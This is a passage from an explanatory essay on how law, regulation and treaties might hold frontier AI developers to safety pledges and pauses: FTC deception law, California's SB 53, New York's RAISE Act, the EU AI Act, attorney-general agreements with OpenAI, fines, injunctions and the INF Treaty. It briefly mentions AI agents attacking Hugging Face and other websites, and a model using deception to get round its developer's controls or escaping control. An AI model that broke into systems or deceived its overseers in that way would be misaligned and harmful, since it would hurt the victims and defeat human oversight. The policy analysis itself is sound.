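- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the resulting reports and oversee the fixes.

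The accord includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. A company could carry out all four measures without slowing down.

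On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

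The dates make the accord easier to check. In October, nobody could have said whether a company was late in hiring an auditor, but in January anyone can ask for the auditor's name. A company that can't name one still faces no fine, but governments have laws against false statements, such as claiming to have hired an auditor when it had not.

### When a broken pledge becomes a deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to show a contract, anything given in exchange, or an intent to deceive. It can therefore act on some public promises that courts would not enforce as contracts.

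The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order, finalized in 2012, that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC later accused Facebook of breaking the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

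That penalty is a poor guide to what a first breach costs. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5, so the 2012 settlement involved no fine. Since *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the FTC has also found it harder to recover customers' money. A developer in a race might gain everything it wanted from its first broken promise, and the seven years between the settlement and the penalty are much longer than most people expect the race to last.

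A pledge to pause raises two further problems. First, the FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. A bank that chose its AI supplier for its safety record might well have cared, but a student who wanted help with an essay probably would not. Second, the developer can abandon the pledge openly. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its commitment, so nobody could accuse it of pretending to keep the commitment after that date. If it had left the commitment on its website and secretly trained a model that broke it, the FTC would have had a much better case.

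Deception law therefore penalizes a developer for secretly breaking a pledge but not for openly withdrawing it. In the repeated game, restraint was harder to sustain when a developer needed two years to notice that the other was racing. The law still helps rivals because a developer that has to announce its change of mind lets them respond without that delay.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents including the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the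 attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the claim about unfair conduct succeeds, it would matter more for a race between developers than the claim about misleading statements, because a developer cannot avoid such a claim by being honest about the risks it takes.

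Bonta could also gather evidence in a way that a rival developer could not. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, weeks before he sued. Unlike a private plaintiff, an attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether there is a case, which raises q for breaches that leave few traces outside the company.

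### Statutes that make developers follow their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies the idea to AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through, for example, an AI-assisted weapon or a model escaping control.

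A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The count includes later training of an earlier model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one run into two runs of 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations until outside testers have approved its safeguards, and then trains one without their approval. Because the pledge is now a legal duty, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, and he does not have to prove that anyone relied on the promise or lost money.

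But the developer wrote the duty and may rewrite it. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to wait before the change takes effect. Read literally, the Act would let a developer remove the promise on Monday, start the training run on Tuesday and tell the public nearly four weeks later. The Act does not define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, so the developer might also decide that a change was too small to announce.

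The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general does not have to show that the statement affected a customer's choice. The Act exempts statements the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

A company can also decide which promises to put in its legally enforceable document. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its promise to pause. An attorney general might argue that both documents count as frameworks under the Act's broad definition, which gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of both.

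SB 53 may do more to help the state detect violations than to punish them. Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can report specific dangers or violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. Internal use is the stage of development that rivals and customers find hardest to see.

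Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But this duty is narrow, because most of the incidents that qualify involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer might have to report it only if the model had used deception to get round the developer's controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

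### Direct duties and audits

The government can instead write the duty itself. New York's legislature tried this in the first version of the RAISE Act it passed, which banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers in New York will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish and follow a framework, though, as in California, they decide what it promises. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the first version.

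Illinois's SB 315 addresses a different weakness, the difficulty of proving violations, by providing for independent audits. An auditor can catch a developer that claims to follow its framework but doesn't. But if the framework allows a dangerous training run, an auditor who checks only for compliance has to report the run as compliant.

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to imposing a direct duty. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. A developer can choose its methods and rewrite its own safety framework, but it cannot release itself from the duty to reduce the risks.

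The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A duty to reduce systemic risk is vague, so the Commission may spend years arguing with a company over whether it did enough. The Act also regulates mainly what companies put on the European market, so a developer that trains a powerful model in the United States and uses it only for its own research may face little risk of enforcement.

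### Agreements with attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. To restructure in 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both negotiated conditions for not opposing the plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said that after investigating for a year and a half he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and ensure that "safety will be prioritized", as well as a commitment from OpenAI to stay in California.

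The most important terms concern who decides about safety. OpenAI's nonprofit can still appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can require safety measures, including stopping a model's release.

This solves a problem the directors in *Omnicare* faced. A board that halts a profitable product for safety reasons does not have to explain to stockholders why it ignored their interests, because it has agreed to ignore them on safety questions. The terms still do not require the committee to halt anything, so its members can approve a dangerous model without breaking the agreement if they sincerely think it is safe.

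OpenAI is liable if it departs from the terms, and the two attorneys general can then go to court under both the agreement and their authority over charities. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance, so it cannot quietly rewrite the terms as it could a framework under SB 53. A and B could cancel their contract because nobody else was a party to it, but OpenAI's agreement is with public officials who earn nothing from the race.

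Attorneys general could set conditions on how OpenAI is run only because it started as a charity. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not, so no attorney general has had the same chance with them. Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general had most of their bargaining power before the restructuring, when they could still have tried to block it.

### Fines against gains

The condition for deterring a lone racer, qD > 2, does not change if the money goes to the state instead of the rival. But a fine has an advantage over contract damages when both developers want to race, because they cannot release each other from a law. In the earlier example, A and B released each other from their contract after a technical advance raised the payoff from racing together to 4 each. If the law fined every racer, each would get 4 − qD, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if qD > 1.

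None of the laws described here forbids racing, so this advantage is still theoretical. The fines are also far too small. The table applies them to an imaginary developer with revenue of $20 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
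| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose this developer would gain $10 billion by breaking its framework and racing ahead. Even if California were certain to catch it, the fine for one violation would be 0.01% of the gain. If each day of a 100-day training run counted as a separate violation, the fines would total $100 million, or 1% of the gain. The maximum European fine would be 6% of the gain. If q were 0.25, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion, twice the company's annual revenue, to deter the developer.

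Older consumer laws sometimes allow much larger totals because a small penalty can be multiplied by the number of victims or messages. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. If a court counted each subscriber who read a false safety claim as a separate violation, a developer with millions of subscribers could in theory owe billions. But judges have wide discretion over the amount and also consider how serious the conduct was.

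Small fines can still influence a company that mostly wants to obey the law. Its lawyers may refuse to approve a plain violation however small the fine, and a lawsuit by the state can frighten customers and investors. These effects probably deter the company much more than a $1 million fine does. But they are weakest when the company expects a prize so large that it will hardly need its old customers.

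### Orders to stop

An order to stop may matter more than a fine because, like an injunction won by a rival, it takes away the gain from racing. A government can obtain such an order more easily than a rival developer can. A rival usually has to provide security, but American federal agencies are exempt, and Florida's courts may waive the requirement for the state. A government can also point to the danger to the public, whereas a rival suing on a contract has to begin with its own losses.

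Florida is testing how far this can go. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His lawyers cited Sam Altman's calls for a slowdown and wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

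OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI can end its own pause when it likes, but it would need a judge's permission to end one that a court had ordered by injunction.

Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier's challenge to Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said. Even a sincere company would have good reason to refuse, because the order would bind only OpenAI, leaving it with the payoff of 0 while its competitors raced. According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide policies. That answer would also suit a company that would rather not stop, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do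 if a judge could bind every company.

Uthmeier also has to persuade a state judge that a danger from future models justifies stopping work done largely outside Florida. Because his case covers other matters, such as children's data and chatbots that imitate people, a judge could grant him an order on those and refuse one on model development.

The European Commission can restrict sales without first getting a judge's approval, although the company may challenge the decision in court. If the imaginary developer earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, losing that market for about six weeks would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine. But the developer could keep training its next model during that time. SB 53 does not itself provide for orders to stop, so California's attorney general would have to seek one under another law, such as the one against unfair competition.

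### Incumbents, rigid rules and weak agencies

Leading companies may help to write rules that mainly burden their competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the private process the US government and the leading developers were using in August to work out rules. SB 53 tries to avoid this problem by reserving its heaviest duties and its penalties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

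This protects small businesses but leaves a gap. A new company with several billion dollars from investors and no sales could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have to publish some information and report critical incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so, and the company would not need a framework. Such a newcomer is what made a contract among three developers so fragile. A threshold based on spending on computation would cover this company and still exempt ordinary start-ups.

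Others object that fixed rules go out of date too quickly in AI. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. It wrote detailed thresholds in 2023 and found two and a half years later that it could not tell whether its models had crossed them. SB 53 addresses the problem by letting developers update their own frameworks and by having a state department recommend changes to the Act's main definitions every year. But developers can also use their freedom to update frameworks to weaken their promises.

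Legislators could let a developer tighten its framework at once but require it to publish any weaker version 90 days before relying on it. Rivals and officials would have time to react before the training run began. The developer might dispute whether a change weakened the framework, but it would have to make that argument to an attorney general.

The most serious objection is that agencies lack the staff and political support to enforce these duties against some of the world's richest companies. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

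California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which at least shows that a state can act fairly quickly. Bonta's office is also building technical expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Private plaintiffs may also help with enforcement. Duball reports that a class action over the same attack cites SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, although only the attorney general can collect the Act's fines.

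An agency cannot enforce laws that a higher authority sets aside, however many staff it has. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Congress has not passed a national law to replace them.

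## What binds the government that enforces

Fines and orders to stop deter a developer only if it expects the government to keep enforcing the law. But governments change their policies, and no higher authority can make a national government keep its promises. A state powerful enough to collect billions from the world's largest companies can also repeal the law that lets it do so. Economists have studied this problem most closely in the debts of kings, because loans leave a good record of whom people trusted.

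### The king's debts

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £96,000 in London at 10%, promising to repay it in a year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. They then received no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% on its own authority and repaid them only in 1628.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Crown's ability to ignore the terms of its loans hurt the Crown itself, because few people would willingly lend to it. A ruler can try to earn trust by keeping his promises, but they find that rulers very seldom did so consistently. A king who may lose his throne next year cares little whether anyone will lend to him in ten years, so concern for his reputation doesn't restrain him in wartime, when he most needs money. Kings also treated one group of lenders worse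 once they had found another. For example, Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began operating there on a larger scale.

A ruler can instead accept limits that he cannot remove alone. England's kings did so after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a tax to pay the interest. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the people who would lose from a default could now veto it.

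Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The government paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693, 6–8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. A borrower who suddenly borrows much more would normally pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the risk had fallen sharply.

Parliament might have started breaking promises in the king's place. North and Weingast think the need for so many others to agree prevented this. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts protected private property from both.

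### What historians dispute

Later research has weakened the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

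Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the amount lent is better evidence than the interest rate. Lenders who distrust a government mostly refuse to lend, since charging higher interest would give it more reason to default. England had no long-term debt backed by taxes until 1693, but owed £29.6 million of it by 1715. War explains only part of the increase in borrowing. Parliament authorised loans worth about 5% of the Crown's income each year under James II and 46% in 1699–1700, when the country was at peace.

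But Cox thinks North and Weingast misidentified the veto that mattered. If the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, the king or Parliament can cause a default by refusing to approve another tax, and neither can prevent it alone. Parliament had instead gained a veto over new debt, and it kept the king dependent by granting taxes for short periods. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to cut off 69% of William and Mary's annual income, compared with 7% of James II's.

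Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that the Revolution helped the economy because it put party ministries in charge of policy, and the Whigs who dominated them had a programme of modernisation. They do not think it solved a problem of credible commitment.

It therefore seems doubtful that a new constitution quickly lowered England's borrowing costs. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that lenders trusted the king and Parliament together with larger sums than they had ever trusted to the king alone. Cox's point about default also applies to an AI pause, which needs someone to pay inspectors and bring cases. A veto can stop a government from repealing the rule, but it cannot make anyone do either of these things.

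### Promises to future governments

The settlement of 1688 also left Parliament unbound. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, argues that the settlement moved the commitment problem from the Crown to Parliament, which can make or repeal any law and so cannot bind itself to keep one. For example, Law argues that Parliament could not irrevocably commit Britain to the European Union, which Britain left in 2020.

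American law has a similar principle, which Posner and Vermeule (2002) quote in *Legislative Entrenchment* as "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". They argue that the rule lacks a good justification but accept that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom. The rule is appealing because voters who elect a new Congress expect it to be able to change the law. But it also means that Congress can't promise developers that a law requiring all of them to pause will last.

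Governments can bind themselves somewhat more firmly by contract. The US Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. New York and New Jersey had promised people who bought bonds from their Port Authority that they would limit how much of its reserves went to commuter railways, and then repealed the promise. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal under the clause. But it also said that a state cannot contract away its power to protect health and safety, so a state's promise never to restrict a developer's models would be among the easiest to break. The clause does not apply to the federal government.

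People may be unable to collect money that a government owes them. As Law explains, they can sue a government only with its consent, which it may withdraw. Even if they win, they can't collect a judgment against the United States until Congress provides the money, which no court can force it to do. In the late nineteenth century, Louisiana and North Carolina amended their constitutions to prohibit repaying their bonds in full. Some bondholders transferred their bonds to New York and New Hampshire, which had offered to sue on their behalf, but the Supreme Court threw out the case because those states were acting only as collection agents.

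### United States v. Winstar

The main modern case on the federal government's promises is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, failed. The federal agency that insured their deposits did not have enough money to close them all and pay the depositors, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones.

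Few buyers would take over a failing thrift without an inducement, because the failing thrifts owed much more than they owned, so the regulators offered favourable accounting. If a buyer took over a thrift with assets of $100 million and debts of $110 million, for example, the regulators would let the buyer record the missing $10 million as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it towards the capital that thrifts had to hold. In 1989 Congress passed a law that forbade this. Three thrifts that had relied on the regulators' promise sued. Regulators had already seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital.

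Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, although no single opinion had a majority for all its reasoning. Justice Souter's opinion, which three others joined in large part, treated the contracts as a kind of insurance. The regulators had promised that the government would bear the loss if the law changed, but not that Congress would leave the law alone, which they had no power to promise. Justice Scalia, writing for three justices, thought the government had promised in unmistakable terms to regulate the thrifts in a particular way. On either view, Congress could change the rules as long as the government paid damages.

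Payment was slow and not generous. Glendale Federal, one of the three, won about $909 million at trial in 1999, but appeals and a second hearing had cut this to about $381 million by 2004, fifteen years after the law changed.

A developer could seek similar protection through a contract requiring the government to compensate it for pausing if officials stopped enforcing the same rule against its rivals. Without such a contract, it would probably get nothing. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v Atchison* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a statute normally just declares a policy, which lasts until the legislature chooses another. A developer that paused because it expected California to enforce SB 53 against everyone could not sue if the law disappeared.

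### How easily each kind of rule disappears

Some public rules are much harder to reverse than others.

| Kind of rule | Who can reverse it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Votes in both chambers, usually including 60 of 100 senators |
| Agency regulation | The agency | Public notice, comments, written reasons and possible lawsuits |
| Executive order | The president | Nothing but a new signature |
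| Agency guidance | The agency | Usually a vote or an announcement |
| Enforcement policy | The officials who choose cases | Often nothing, and they need not announce it |

For a time, the most important American rule on frontier AI was an executive order. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring the reports regularly but had not finished it. A completed regulation would have taken longer to undo.

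Guidance is nearly as fragile. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. A developer that had designed a joint safety project around the guidelines' "safety zones" would have lost that assurance at once, even though Congress had not changed the Sherman Act.

Officials can also leave a statute in place but not enforce it. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against what they said was an unapproved use of the drugs. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review such refusals. In 2024, Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce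 it, and he extended the reprieve several times while negotiating a sale. Apple and Google, which risked fines of $5,000 per user, put the app back in their stores after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

A statute that lets private plaintiffs sue is less exposed to this. The four subscribers who sued the leading developers under the Sherman Act did not need anyone's permission. But only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so its enforcement depends heavily on who holds that office.

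### The dispute over state AI laws

State laws are also vulnerable because Congress can pre-empt them, or override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and states that kept laws the administration considered onerous could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force or on course to take effect unless a court or Congress intervenes.

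Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one product, and that Congress should handle dangers to the whole country. A strong federal statute would also be better for a developer worried about its rivals, because it would cover every rival in the United States and be hard to repeal. But Congress could pre-empt the state laws and put little or nothing in their place.

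Developers are more likely to remain regulated if several governments regulate them. If three laws each had an even chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 87.5%. But state laws are not fully independent, because Congress could pre-empt them all with one vote. The European Union's AI Act would survive that vote, although it mainly covers what companies sell in Europe.

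### Relying on rivals being held to the rules

A developer that follows a rule early takes a risk it could avoid by waiting. Suppose a law imposes an expected fine of 3 on anyone who races, as long as the government enforces it. Developer A must decide now whether to hold back. Developer B can wait, and will hold back only if the government is still enforcing the law when B decides. The table gives A's payoff, based on the original game.

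| | Government keeps enforcing, so B restrains | Government stops, so B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

Let s be the probability that the government keeps enforcing the law. A expects 3s from restraint and 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s, from racing, so restraint is better for A only if s is above one half. The fine would deter a lone racer if enforcement were certain, but A will still race if it thinks the law is more likely than not to lapse.

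A larger fine helps, since with an expected fine of 5, A would hold back if s were above a quarter. But it also gives developers more reason to lobby against the law. In the earlier example, after a technical advance, each developer got 4 if both raced and 3 if both held back, so A and B would gain 2 between them if the law were repealed. They can't release each other from a statute as they could from a contract, but under *Noerr* they may lawfully join in asking Congress to repeal it.

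Delay lowers s. If a rule has an 80% chance of surviving each year and a case takes three years, the rule has about a 51% chance of lasting until the case ends. With q at 0.25, the fine needed to deter a lone racer then rises from 8 to almost 16.

North and Weingast's account suggests giving more people a veto over changes, especially those who would lose from them. But the main losers from a broken pause are members of the public, who are harder to organise than London's lenders were. Vetoes also make rules hard to pass and to tighten, and the obstacles that would protect a federal law on frontier AI have helped prevent Congress from passing one.

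### Treaties without a sovereign

A pause limited to American companies would leave out China's developers. The two governments could each order their own developers to stop, but each would have to rely on the other to enforce its own order. No court could force either government to do so. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its judgments. After the court ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

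*The Limits of Leviathan* (2006), by the American law professors Robert Scott and Paul Stephan, applies contract theory to treaties. Its view of them is less gloomy than that of Hobbes, who would have concluded that they are only words. The book distinguishes formal enforcement, in which a court or tribunal decides whether a state has broken its promise and imposes a consequence, from informal enforcement, in which states retaliate, withdraw cooperation or trust the offender less.

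Scott and Stephan argue that formal enforcement is not always better than informal enforcement. A tribunal can act only on facts that someone can prove, while a government can respond to whatever it observes. Formal enforcement may also weaken the willingness to cooperate that some agreements depend on, much as Bohnet and colleagues expected moderately effective courts to crowd out honesty. States may therefore have good reasons to choose informal enforcement, and Scott and Stephan criticise judges who enforce treaties more strictly than the signatories intended.

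An agreement between two governments to pause AI would probably have to rely mainly on informal enforcement. For example, an intelligence agency might learn from an informant that the other side had resumed training, but showing the evidence to a tribunal would expose the informant. Formal enforcement could still work inside each country, where the government can fine developers or shut down their data centres. The treaty would only have to give both governments enough reason to do so.

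### The INF Treaty and its exit clause

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what informal enforcement can achieve and how it can fail. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each side inspected the other's sites until 2001.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The treaty provided a commission where the two sides could discuss such complaints, but no judge to decide them. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. China was in the position of developer C, which gained by staying out while A and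 B held back.

Either side could leave by giving six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to say what the events were, but nobody else could overrule its judgment, and it owed no damages. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. It had started researching such a missile while the treaty was in force, which the treaty allowed.

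A commitment can still be useful with an exit clause, because leaving openly does less harm than cheating secretly. In the developers' game, a player that secretly races while the other holds back gets 5. If it has to give enough notice for the other to prepare, both race from the day the agreement ends and it gets 1, less than the 3 it had under the agreement. It would therefore leave openly only if its circumstances had changed, as they did for A and B after the technical advance. In an AI treaty, six months' notice might be enough if the other side had kept its chips ready to run, but would be too short if it had sold them or let its engineers go.

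Governments may also refuse to sign a treaty without the clause. Few would promise to hold back a military technology forever, just as few boards would agree to a long pause without a fiduciary out.

Leaving a treaty can be much easier than joining one. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court declined to decide in *Goldwater v Carter* (1979) whether a president may end a treaty alone, and presidents have continued to end treaties this way. In practice, a president can end a treaty more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

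### Why states keep most treaties

In *How Nations Behave* (1968), the lawyer Louis Henkin observed that almost all countries keep almost all their international obligations almost all of the time. Airliners cross borders and embassies stay open even though no world court compels countries to allow it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in a 1996 article that compliance may be high because most treaties require little of the states that sign them. If a country promises to do roughly what it would have done anyway, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave under a treaty that required a real sacrifice.

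The INF Treaty did require a sacrifice, and for about two decades it seems to have worked. Each side wanted the other's missiles gone, inspectors could count the missiles being destroyed, and either side could build new ones if the other cheated. A few extra missiles would not have won the Cold War, so a small violation would have gained little.

A treaty can also put economic pressure on countries to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers. Every country has since joined. An AI treaty could try the same approach with advanced chips, but the few countries that make the chips and the equipment used to produce them would need to take part.

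The United States and China only partly meet these conditions. Both would suffer from a disaster that crossed borders, and each could resume development if the other cheated. But training is harder to see than a missile factory, and many officials in both countries believe a lead in AI could bring a lasting military and economic advantage. A treaty is least likely to hold if either government believes a few months of cheating could decide the race.

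### Talks between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments are not yet negotiating a pause. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

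ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, but the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless in a statement about talks, but in a treaty the two sides would have to agree on which systems the term covered.

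According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He did not mention a limit on development.

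Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

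Informal enforcement suits an incident channel much better than a pause, for the same reasons that reputation suits accident reports between developers. The channel could also help with a later agreement, because it would give officials practice in judging whether reports are true.

Even this modest arrangement depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. SB 53 may not cover many such break-ins, and its incident reports go to California's emergency services office, not to the federal officials who would have to warn Beijing.
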